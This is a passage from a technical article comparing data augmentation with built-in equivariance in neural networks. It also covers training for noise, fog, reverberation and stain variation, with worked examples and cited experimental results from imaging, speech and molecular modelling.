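| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Mirrored, 0° | Mirrored, 90° | Mirrored, 180° | Mirrored, 270° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Patch B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

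Without augmentation, the training set contains each patch in only one position, which depends on how a technician happened to lay the tissue on the glass. Patch A might count as 0.1 or as 0.4. Chen, Dobriban and Lee prove that if all positions are equally likely, the variance of the loss splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between the patches' averages + average variance within a patch

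If patches like A and B are equally common, this is 0.05 = 0.04 + 0.01. Augmentation removes the 0.01 and leaves the mean loss unchanged. The training set then estimates the network's performance as precisely as a set with 25% more patches would without augmentation (0.05/0.04 = 1.25). The gain is far less than eightfold because eight copies of one tumour don't show what other tumours look like.

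The result changes if the positions are not equally likely. Suppose every image the model receives in use is in the first position. Its average loss is then 0.35, but augmented training optimises the average over all positions, which is 0.40. This mismatch introduces a bias that grows with the difference between the real data and the transformed copies. Augmentation helps only if it reduces variance by enough to outweigh this bias.

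Developers can limit the bias by using smaller transformations, which keep the data realistic but do less to stop the network from memorising individual examples. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) relates this trade-off to the furthest distance a transformation can move an input. The paper also cites evidence that the same augmentation can improve accuracy on some classes and lower it on others.

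Augmentation makes a network only partly symmetric. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on rotated, shifted and resized images, which raised one of its equivariance scores from about 0.45 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. In a network that draws outlines, invariance at the end of the encoder (the half that condenses the image) rose from about 0.09 to 0.18.

### What built-in symmetry guarantees

An equivariant network has the same error at every orientation, including orientations absent from its training data. Suppose a network f predicts where some points will move, y is the correct answer and g is a rotation. Then

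‖f(gx) − gy‖ = ‖g f(x) − gy‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖

The first step uses equivariance, and the second holds because rotation preserves lengths.

The guarantee is only that the error is equal across orientations, so the error can still be large. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained an equivariant network and an ordinary network with seven times as many parameters on simulated points seen from a limited range of angles. An error of 1 is as bad as predicting no movement. With 512 examples, the equivariant network had an error of 0.43 at both familiar and new orientations, while the ordinary network had an error of 0.22 at familiar orientations and 3.15 at new ones.

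Chen, Dobriban and Lee show that a method restricted to symmetric models can need fewer training examples than augmentation, which also searches among asymmetric models. Consistent with this, in the lymph-node experiment by Veeling and colleagues, a network with the eight symmetries built in was more accurate than an ordinary one trained on transformed copies.

### The cost of near-exact symmetry

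Augmentation can in principle make some models exactly symmetric, but the number of transformed copies needed rises steeply. Suppose part of a model's output varies with the input's angle θ as cos 4θ. This part equals 1 at 0° and after every quarter turn, but −1 at 45°, so training only on quarter turns would never reveal the variation. Training on copies at five equally spaced angles can remove it, because cos 4θ averages to zero over those angles.

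*The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman, 2026) proves a general version for polynomial models fitted by least squares. In two dimensions, a model of degree K needs K + 1 equally spaced angles. In three dimensions, the paper lists published sets of 43 rotations for degree 4, 960 for degree 14 and 207,576 for degree 51. However the rotations are chosen, their number must grow at least with the cube of the degree.

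Most developers draw rotations at random instead. The remaining asymmetry then shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of rotations, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rotations. The proofs don't cover neural networks, which may behave differently.

Whether the leftover asymmetry matters depends on the task. Klintebäck and colleagues consider simulations of molecules, where the rotational symmetry of the energy keeps the total angular momentum constant. A slightly asymmetric model does not conserve it, and the error can grow exponentially over millions of steps. But if a chemist only wants the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy, a small error in the model causes a small error in the answer. A tissue classifier is closer to the second case, because it makes one prediction per image and a slight asymmetry changes the diagnosis only when that prediction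 is near the cut-off.

### Training on part of the range

A more serious failure occurs when the training copies omit some of the orientations that appear in use. Wang varied the range of rotations used to train an ordinary network and measured its error at orientations outside that range relative to its error at those within it.

| Network and training rotations | Error ratio, 2D | Error ratio, 3D |
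|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, none | 67 | 951 |
| Ordinary, narrowest range | 119 | 38 |
| Ordinary, all rotations | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Equivariant, none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Full coverage almost closed the gap. In a related test with full coverage and growing amounts of data, the augmented network's error at new orientations fell below that of the equivariant network. But the augmented network was still only approximately symmetric, because rotating its input gave a result that differed by 5% to 8% from rotating its output, compared with about 0.00001% for the equivariant network.

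More data and larger networks didn't make up for rotations missing from training. When the training rotations covered half the circle in two dimensions, the ratio of error at unfamiliar orientations to error at familiar ones rose from 30 with the smallest network and dataset to 49 with the largest. Part of that rise occurred because the extra data reduced the error at familiar orientations.

Wang also used the networks to plan movements that turn an object to a target angle. The ordinary network's final error in the angle was 1.40 times as large at new orientations as at those seen in training. The augmented network's error was 1.07 times as large, and the equivariant network's did not change. The augmented network's approximate symmetry therefore made its planning slightly less accurate at new orientations. These experiments were all small, and the equivariant network probably had an advantage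 because the simulated motion followed rules made from the same kinds of operations as that network.

### Why many developers prefer augmentation

Augmentation takes a few lines of code and works with any network. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes it as simple, intuitive and fast. An equivariant network generally needs more computation for each prediction, and a suitable design may not exist. Klintebäck and colleagues cite studies in which built-in symmetry made training harder or reduced performance.

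An ordinary network can also depart from a symmetry that is only approximate. Wang tested this by adding to the simulation an effect that acted along one fixed direction. As the effect grew stronger, the equivariant network's error rose from 0.44 to 0.84, because it could not treat one direction differently from the others. Even then, its error at new orientations was slightly lower than that of an ordinary network trained without augmentation, which was 0.94.

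Developers can sometimes restore a symmetry by giving the model the information that breaks it. For example, gravity breaks rotational symmetry by singling out one direction. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) simulates colliding objects and gives the network the direction of gravity as an input, rotating it with the scene. A driving model can be told which side of the road traffic uses in the same way. This works only if the developer knows what breaks the symmetry.

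AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, is the best-known case of a switch from built-in symmetry to augmentation. AlphaFold 2 attached a coordinate frame to each amino acid and positioned these frames using operations that respect rotational symmetry. AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules, for which the frames would have added a lot of complexity. The developers had already found that AlphaFold 2 was only modestly less accurate with a much simpler version of the frame-based part. In AlphaFold 3, they replaced that part with an ordinary network that starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step. They trained this network on randomly rotated and shifted structures.

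According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit in an equivariant architecture. This is good evidence that a leading model can do without one, but it only weakly supports the claim that augmentation is better, because the prediction method, the training data and the range of molecules all changed at the same time.

### Which symmetries transformers learn easily

AlphaFold 3 and many similar models use transformers, which may suit rotations unusually well. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify objects given as sets of points in space, using a limited number of transformed copies of each. The model learned shifts, rotations and changes of size most easily. Combinations of these were harder on a standard set of everyday objects. Transformations that change angles,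 such as stretching or slanting an object, were hardest, and they stayed harder to learn even with many more copies.

The way attention compares points may explain this. For points x and y, the score that determines how much one influences the other has the form xᵀBy, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product x·y, which doesn't change when both points are rotated. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), whose dot product is still 1. Slanting the plane so that (a, b) becomes (a + b, b) moves the original points to (1, 0) and (2, 1), whose dot product is 2.

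The trained transformer didn't learn this exact B, but its attention scores hardly changed when the researchers rotated the object. To handle shifts, it appeared to subtract the position of one landmark point from the positions of the others. To handle changes of size, it relied on a standard layer that rescales its inputs.

The transformer also remained mostly invariant to larger transformations than it had seen in training. This seems to contradict Wang's results on partial coverage, but Wang's ordinary network was a simpler type without attention. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also tested DeepSets, another simple design, which extrapolated poorly and performed close to chance on large shifts. Whether a network can fill in missing orientations therefore depends on its architecture as well as its training data.

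The findings don't transfer directly to tissue images or road scenes, because the transformer received the coordinates of each point, which made rotation a simple operation on its inputs. An image transformer receives patches of pixels, and rotating the image changes the contents of every patch.

### Data with a preferred orientation

The orientation of the data can carry useful information even when a symmetry leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, people rarely write a 6 or a 9 upside down, so a network can use orientation to distinguish them. If the training data is augmented with half turns, the same shape appears with both labels, and the network can no longer distinguish many 6s from 9s. A network with built-in rotation invariance has the same problem.

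Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, measure how strongly a dataset prefers certain orientations. They randomly rotate half of the examples and train a classifier to identify which ones they rotated. If the dataset has no preferred orientation, the classifier can do no better than 50%. For a single object with r possible orientations, of which m occur equally often, the best possible accuracy is

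1 − m/(2r)

For an image with eight possible positions, this gives 94% if the object is always upright, 88% if it appears equally often in two positions, and 50% if it appears equally often in all eight. The test showed that some positions are much more common than others in several standard datasets, including QM9, a set of small molecules, and ModelNet40, a set of everyday objects.

A dataset's preferred orientation is useful only if it helps to predict the label, and the team measured this separately. They also analysed a simple linear model on a task where the correct answer doesn't depend on orientation. An orientation-dependent feature can still help, because it may correlate with a feature that determines the answer but that the model has learned imperfectly. Augmentation prevents the model from using the orientation-dependent feature. In this analysis, augmentation always helped models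 with fewer parameters than examples, but it could harm larger ones. On real data, equivariant methods improved results on some datasets with preferred orientations but not on others.

Orientation information that improves accuracy on such a dataset may not help on data from elsewhere. People will also write new digits upright, but some preferred orientations, such as those of crystal structures, come from a convention of the people who prepared the files. A model that relies on such a convention has learned a shortcut that may fail on files from another laboratory. Discarding that information can make the model more robust to distribution shift, even if it lowers the score on an internal test.

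### Comparisons at growing scale

Brehmer and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one of similar design to predict the motion of simulated colliding objects. The equivariant transformer's loss was about half that of the ordinary one at every amount of training computation they tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. This is evidence against the common view in machine learning that built-in symmetry helps with little data but loses its value as models and datasets grow.

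Both losses followed power laws, which means that each tenfold increase in computation divided the loss by a constant factor. The fitted curves were

ordinary loss = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

where C is the number of operations. The ordinary transformer's loss is 2.3 times as large at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The advantage might therefore be shrinking slowly, but the difference between the exponents is within the uncertainty.

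On small datasets, augmentation removed the equivariant model's advantage over the ordinary transformer when the transformer went through the data thousands of times. Augmentation made no difference when the transformer saw each example only once, because it saw only one version of each with or without augmentation.

Counting operations may overstate the equivariant transformer's advantage, because its many small operations used the hardware less efficiently. Two models with the same operation count could differ almost tenfold in training time. On the fitted curve, ten times as much computation cuts the ordinary transformer's loss by a factor of 1.9, so a nearly tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the advantage.

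Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, therefore measured training time as well as operations. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The networks with more elaborate built-in symmetry improved faster as training increased, so their lead widened by both measures. An ordinary network trained with an additional loss on rotated copies didn't gain the same benefit. However, the four designs also differed in other ways, such as how many atoms each step of the calculation combined. They also left out ordinary transformers, which were unstable at larger sizes on this task.

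*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale, training the same architecture with the same settings on QM9, once with built-in symmetry and once with augmentation. The equivariant version's error fell faster as the training set grew, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate with little data, contrary to the common view that built-in symmetry helps most when data is scarce.

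These experiments suggest that built-in symmetry will probably remain useful at scale in physical simulations, where the symmetry is exact. None of them tested medical images, road scenes or speech, which have fewer symmetries and where a new scanner or accent can hurt performance more than a new angle.

### Choosing between them

The choice between augmentation and built-in symmetry depends most on whether the symmetry is exact and whether the task needs it to be. Both are true of a long molecular simulation, which favours building the symmetry in. For tissue slides the symmetry is nearly exact, but small violations rarely matter and a developer can easily cover every orientation during training, so augmentation is the sensible default for a large pathology model. Chen, Foit and colleagues found that enforcing the eight symmetries in such models adds little accuracy. A small network trained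 on a few hundred labelled slides has more to gain from built-in symmetry.

If training examples can't cover the full range of transformations, building the symmetry into the model is safer than learning it through augmentation, provided that the developer can specify the transformation. Neither method should aim for full rotation symmetry when orientation carries information that will still hold in use, as on a chest X-ray. Augmentation with small tilts is better suited to such images.

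## Training for noise, blur, fog and reverberation

Heavy blur and thick fog destroy information, so they can't be undone the way a quarter turn of an image can. Developers therefore train networks on corrupted examples. This works well for those corruptions and similar ones, but it can make a model worse at handling others.

### Why a symmetric layer can't handle a corruption

Take a blur C that replaces each pair of pixels with two copies of their average. It turns both the row a = 0, 4, 0, 4 and the row b = 2, 2, 2, 2 into 2, 2, 2, 2. A model f that is invariant to C must therefore satisfy

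f(a) = f(Ca) = f(Cb) = f(b)

so it gives both rows the same answer even when they are sharp. If fine stripes distinguish one type of tissue from another, this model can't tell the two apart in any image. Quarter turns never cause this problem, because two different images remain different after the same turn.

Averaging the output over transformed copies fails too, because blurring a blurry image further can't produce the sharp copy. A more realistic goal is a model that stays correct as long as the input contains enough evidence and becomes less confident when it doesn't.

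### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

The effect of training on noise is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … Add independent random noise ε to each input, with mean zero and variance σ². The squared error, averaged over the noise, is

average of (y − w·(x + ε))² = (y − w·x)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Expanding the square shows why. The cross term, −2(y − w·x)(w·ε), averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. The last term, (w·ε)², averages to σ² times the sum of the squared weights because the noise values are independent. Training on noisy copies is therefore the same as training on clean data with a penalty on large weights, which is called ridge regression. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that this equivalence is exact for linear regression.

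Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then give the same predictions on clean images, but the penalty is σ² for the first pair and σ²/2 for the second. The second pair therefore has a lower loss in noise training, because averaging the two pixels cancels some of the noise.

It also discards weak signals first. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, input i has variance Sᵢ and its best weight on clean data is aᵢ, noise training gives

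wᵢ = aᵢ Sᵢ / (Sᵢ + σ²)

With σ² = 1, an input with variance 99 keeps 99% of its weight, while one with variance 0.25 keeps only 20%.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the penalty to neural networks. Small noise changes a network's output by roughly the noise times the slope of the output, so slopes take the place of weights:

noisy error ≈ clean error + σ²[(∂f/∂x₁)² + (∂f/∂x₂)² + …]

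If the output has a slope of 3 with respect to one input, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in that input adds 0.01 × 9, or 0.09, to the average squared error. The noise also adds a term that depends on the curvature of the output. Bishop showed that this term is negligible at the minimum of the error, because the output there almost equals the average correct answer for each input. The result assumes small noise, plenty of data and a flexible network.

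The penalty reduces sensitivity equally in every direction. Some directions correspond to real differences between tumour and normal tissue, so too much noise makes a network ignore useful evidence. Training on rotated copies, by contrast, reduces sensitivity only to rotation.

### Simulating noise, echo and fog

Engineers measure the strength of background noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, which is 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power). At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 they are equal. To mix speech s with a noise recording n at a chosen ratio, software computes

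x = s + αn, where α = √(speech power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10)))

If the speech has power 4 and the noise recording power 1, a ratio of 10 decibels requires α = √0.4, or about 0.63.

Echo consists of delayed, usually fainter copies of the sound. The room impulse response h is what a microphone records after a single sharp click, and software applies it to speech by convolution:

x[t] = h[0]s[t] + h[1]s[t−1] + h[2]s[t−2] + …

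If h is 1, 0, 0.5 and the speech is 2, 3, the microphone records 2, 3, 1, 1.5.

In *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, Ko, Peddinti and colleagues trained recognisers on telephone speech with added reverberation and noise, and tested them on real recordings from distant microphones. They created the reverberation with room impulse responses, some calculated for imaginary rooms and others measured in real ones. They added noises from specific points in the room, at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 decibels. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

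| Training data | Distant microphones | Telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 56.3 | 15.4 |
| Simulated echo only | 39.3 | 16.4 |
| Clean speech and simulated echo | 40.4 | 14.9 |
| Clean speech and measured echo | 38.6 | 14.9 |
| Clean speech, simulated echo and noises | 34.9 | 15.0 |
| Clean speech, measured echo and noises | 34.7 | 15.1 |

Training on simulated reverberation improved recognition in real rooms, and keeping clean speech in the training mixture prevented a loss of accuracy on telephone calls. The simulated room responses lacked the rich late echoes of real rooms, but this made little difference once the team added noises. With about 5,100 hours of training data, simulated echo and noises still reduced the word error rate (WER) on distant microphones from 40.9% to 27.0%.

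Fog scatters light from an object out of the camera's view and adds light of its own. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, simulated it with a standard optical formula:

I = R·t + L(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here R is a pixel's brightness in clear air, L is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, β is the thickness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is 2.996/β. Fog means visibility below 1 kilometre.

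With β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is 150 metres. A dark car of brightness 50 in fog of brightness 200 appears as 145 at 50 metres and 193 at 150 metres. Given t, software could reverse the formula by dividing by it, but at 150 metres this would also amplify the camera's noise twentyfold. At 300 metres, the car differs from the fog by less than half a brightness level, so a camera that stores whole levels may not record the car.

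Sakaridis and colleagues added synthetic fog to clear photographs of streets, 550 of which had detailed labels. For another 20,000 images, they used a network's predictions on the clear versions as labels. Training on the foggy versions significantly improved performance on 101 real photographs of foggy roads. Removing the fog with software beforehand gave only a marginal further improvement, perhaps because such software can't recover the lost information.

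The fog formula assumes uniform fog in daylight and needs the distance to every pixel. *SynFog* (2024) points out that inaccurate distances leave holes and sudden jumps in simulated fog. It instead renders entire artificial scenes, some lit by street lamps and headlights.

### Changing the voice and hiding parts of the sound

Speed perturbation plays a recording slightly faster or slower. Developers often combine it with noise and echo, though it isn't a corruption, because reversing the speed change nearly restores the original. If x(t) is the original, the new recording is x(αt). With α = 1.1, ten seconds of speech last 9.1 seconds and every frequency rises by 10%, so a voice at 200 hertz moves to 220. The bands of energy that identify vowels also move, which makes the result sound like a different speaker, according to *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction*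 (2025).

*Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition* (Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, 2015) trained models on copies of the training audio at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times the original speed. On telephone conversations, this reduced the WER from 20.7% to 19.7%, and to 19.3% with longer training. Changing the tempo but not the pitch reduced it only to 20.3%, so most of the benefit came from the shift in frequencies. On a task whose training data already included simulated echo, changing the speed made almost no difference (30.8% against 30.7%). Changing the speed also can't reproduce an accent such as Newcastle's, because it moves all vowels in the same direction.

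*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) hid parts of the spectrogram in each training example, so the network had to recognise words from what remained. It masked up to two bands of frequencies and two stretches of time by replacing them with the average value. Each frequency mask covered up to 27 of the 80 channels, and each time mask covered up to 100 steps, or about a second at the usual spacing. It also used time warping, which stretched one part of the recording and squeezed another.

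On the harder of two LibriSpeech test sets, SpecAugment reduced a large network's WER from 12.5% to 6.8%. A smaller network had a WER of 10.0% with SpecAugment, which rose to 10.1% without time warping, 10.9% without the time masks and 11.0% without the frequency masks. Developers can therefore skip time warping, which takes the most computation. *MultiMed-ST* (2025), a medical speech-translation project, skipped it.

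Park and colleagues found that networks trained this way no longer fitted their training recordings closely, so larger networks and longer training helped. Their best model trained for about 24 days. Recognition improved on LibriSpeech, which consists of read audiobooks, but this doesn't show that the networks are robust to street noise.

### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C was long the standard test of how well image models handle corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the aim was to measure how networks cope with unfamiliar ones.

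Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's)

If a model's average error rate in fog is 60% and AlexNet's is 80%, the model's corruption error for fog is 75%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these scores over all 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition.

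ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Its error on clean images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, so the relative improvement was about twice as large on clean images as on corrupted ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that corruption added, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

Unlike an adversarial test, ImageNet-C measures a model's average performance on software-generated corruptions that do not depend on the model. A model can therefore do well on ImageNet-C and still fail under an adversarial attack.

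### Why training on noise can make fog harder

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained why a gain on one corruption often comes with a loss on another. The table shows percentage accuracy on corrupted small photographs from CIFAR-10, averaged over severities. AutoAugment applies a varied mixture of image transformations, but the team removed changes in brightness and contrast from it. For each test in the last column, they trained a separate network on every available corruption except the one being tested.

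| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment | All other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 93.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 88.4 | 94.5 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 | 90.2 |

Training on images with added Gaussian noise made models much more accurate on shot noise, which looks similar, but much less accurate on fog and low contrast. ImageNet showed a similar trade-off, with accuracy rising from 45% to 70% on Gaussian noise and falling from 57% to 47% on fog.

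Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form edges and texture. Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, but natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so noise mainly obscures fine detail. By the formula for wᵢ above, a linear model trained on noise keeps its weights on the coarse pattern and loses those on the detail. Yin and colleagues found that neural networks behave similarly. Fog and low contrast mainly alter the coarse pattern, which a network trained on noise relies on more heavily.

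To test this, the team added noise restricted to certain frequencies. With noise at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. With high-frequency noise, the noise-trained network did far better.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. When the team also trained a network on random noise with the same strength as fog at each frequency, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not the coarse pattern, which carries most of an image's content. Another likely reason is that fog fades an image in a regular way that random noise doesn't reproduce.

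The last column of the table shows how much similarity between corruptions matters. A network trained without Gaussian blur could still learn from other kinds of blur and gained 22 points, while a network trained without fog gained only 0.6 points from all the other corruptions together.

### AugMix

AutoAugment did better on average than training on noise, which suggests that variety helps. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *AugMix* after earlier experiments showed that networks tend to memorise the specific corruptions in their training data. AugMix makes three copies of an image and applies a random chain of one to three operations to each, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours. It then blends the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. Blending keeps the final image close to the original, whereas long chains alone can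 make it unrecognisable.

A second part of the method rewards stable predictions. It makes two such blends and adds a consistency term to the loss:

loss = L(p₀, y) + λ·JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

Here p₀ is the prediction for the original image, p₁ and p₂ are those for the blends, L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the extra term. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the three predictions are from their average. It is zero if they agree, and about 0.05 if the network gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for one of two classes.

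On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training gave an error of 26.9%. Using random chains reduced it to 17.0%, blending the chains then reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4. It also lowered the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding training images in the style of paintings reduced the mCE further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

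Hendrycks and colleagues left out of training any operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, and performance still improved on all 15. But the resemblance between training and test images may partly explain why it improved more on some corruptions than on others. Blending an image with a slightly shifted copy produces an effect a little like motion blur, and the corruption error fell by 18 points for motion blur, compared with 8 for fog.

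No fixed set of alterations prepares a model for every kind of corruption. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) argues that common image transformations leave a model vulnerable to noise at frequencies they don't affect, and proposes adding wave patterns to the training images to cover those frequencies.

### Models in 2025 and 2026

Most corruptions reduce recent models' accuracy only slightly, but a few reduce it severely. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 133 kinds and strengths of distortion. In the main comparison of nine models, severe darkening reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.6 percentage points, while mild "glass blur", which resembles a view through frosted glass, reduced it by 8.1 points. Strong noise and compression also often had little effect,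 but enlarging the image or stretching small regions of it could reduce accuracy by up to 34 points.

The models could answer about 40% of the questions without the image, so a loss of 34 points removes most of the benefit of having it. But each model lost only 4% to 8% of that benefit on average across all the distortions. Turning the image upside down destroys no information, yet it did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity.

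Larger models were not reliably more robust. The worst loss was 26 points for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 29 for the 30-billion-parameter version. All 11 models have downloadable weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

A model's design may matter more than its size. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites tests of 84 versions of CLIP in which the type of image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. It also cites evidence that CLIP's representations of different classes move closer together as corruption gets stronger, which makes the classes harder to separate.

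In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that common edits such as compression and changes in brightness altered the representations of six models from OpenAI and Meta, and lowered accuracy in tasks that used those representations. Further training made the representations more stable without making them less useful. Speech recognisers also remain vulnerable, as tests with simulated noise and echo in NatWest's bank queries showed.

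### The worst perturbation of a tissue image

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology foundation models and two older convolutional networks with eleven kinds of perturbation. They kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its representations to detect tumours. For each kind of perturbation, they increased the permitted strength in steps and averaged the AUC over all of them:

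perturbation performance index = (AUC₁ + AUC₂ + … + AUC_L) / L

If the AUC is 0.95, 0.75, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.25 at five strengths, the index is 0.55.

| Perturbation | Typical index |
|---|---|
| Pixels: noise, brightness, compression | 0.4–0.6 |
| Stain and colour | 0.6–0.75 |
| Geometry: blur, rotation, cropping, zoom | 0.8–1.0 |

An index of 0.4 is worse than chance, which ordinary random noise would be unlikely to cause. It can occur here because the software searches for the perturbation, within the permitted strength, that most increases the model's error. This search can push the model's predictions for tumours towards "normal" and those for normal tissue towards "tumour". The benchmark therefore measures worst-case robustness, and a low index for noise does not mean that a slightly grainy scan would mislead the model.

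The search method may also explain part of the ranking. For pixel noise, the software uses the model's gradients to adjust many values at once (more than 150,000 in a colour patch of 224 by 224 pixels). For rotation, it can only try random angles. The permitted ranges also differ, so noise and rotation at full strength are not clearly equal in severity.

Robustness improved from small to medium-sized models but levelled off at about 300 to 600 million parameters. Models with more than a billion parameters did no better and sometimes did worse. The models also differed in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. On this evidence, though, a hospital has little reason to choose the largest model for robustness alone.

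Phikon-v2 was among the four most robust models in these tests but among the least robust in the comparisons of medical centres. A laboratory that wants a model to work on another hospital's slides therefore has to test that directly.

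## Learning to ignore the scanner, the stain and the accent

No formula describes exactly how a new scanner changes an image or how an unfamiliar accent changes a recording. Developers therefore can't build invariance to these changes into a model, as they can for 90-degree rotations. Instead, the model has to learn from several domains which differences to ignore. Some methods use the physics of dyes, while others need only a label for the source of each image or recording. The most successful recent methods for tissue images use the same slide scanned on several machines.

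### Standardising the stain

Stain normalisation recolours a slide as if a reference laboratory had stained it. Software can't do this well by simply brightening or darkening the pixels, because dyes absorb light and absorption multiplies. If one layer of dye lets half the red light through, two layers let through a quarter. Optical density turns the multiplication into addition:

OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

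Here I is a pixel's brightness in one colour channel and I₀ is the brightness of bare glass. One layer of the dye has an optical density of 0.3 and two layers have 0.6. In each channel, the contributions of the two dyes add up:

OD = h·H + e·E

where h and e are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin at that pixel, and H and E are how strongly each dye absorbs that colour. The red, green and blue channels give three equations for the two unknown amounts. Macenko and colleagues (2009), in *A method for normalizing histology slides for quantitative analysis*, estimate H and E from the slide itself, using the pixels with the most extreme mixtures of the dyes. The software then keeps h and e, substitutes the reference laboratory's H and E, and converts the result back to brightness.

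Suppose a pixel has h = 1 and e = 0.5, and in the red channel H = 0.6 and E = 0.1. Its optical density is 0.65, so it transmits 22% of the red light. If the reference laboratory's haematoxylin absorbs less red (H = 0.5), the normalised pixel has a density of 0.55 and transmits 28%.

The estimate can fail if a slide contains little of one dye, or if it contains a third colour such as ink or a natural pigment. Many versions also rescale h and e to match the reference slide, which can lighten the unusually dark nuclei of a tumour and so remove evidence of cancer. Normalisation does not change the scanner's sharpness, resolution or compression. But in the tests of rotated tissue images, pathology models were about 7 points more accurate on bowel images with standardised colours.

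### Varying the stain during training

Stain augmentation uses the same separation of dyes but changes their amounts at random:

h′ = αh + β

with separate random values for eosin. If α varies between 0.8 and 1.2, for example, the network sees the same tissue with up to 20% more or less haematoxylin, always with the same label. New slides then need no correction in use. Tellez and colleagues (2019) compared many versions of both methods in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, and recommended always using colour augmentation.

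An α range of 0.8 to 1.2 doesn't prepare a network for a laboratory whose haematoxylin is 50% stronger, but a much wider range trains the network to ignore how dark the nuclei are, even though their darkness can help identify cancer.

Developers can also apply augmentation to an existing foundation model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while keeping the original weights fixed. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained such an adapter with strong augmentations. Models trained with the adapter showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information, though the team concluded only that the features "may" be more robust across domains.

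### Correcting features site by site

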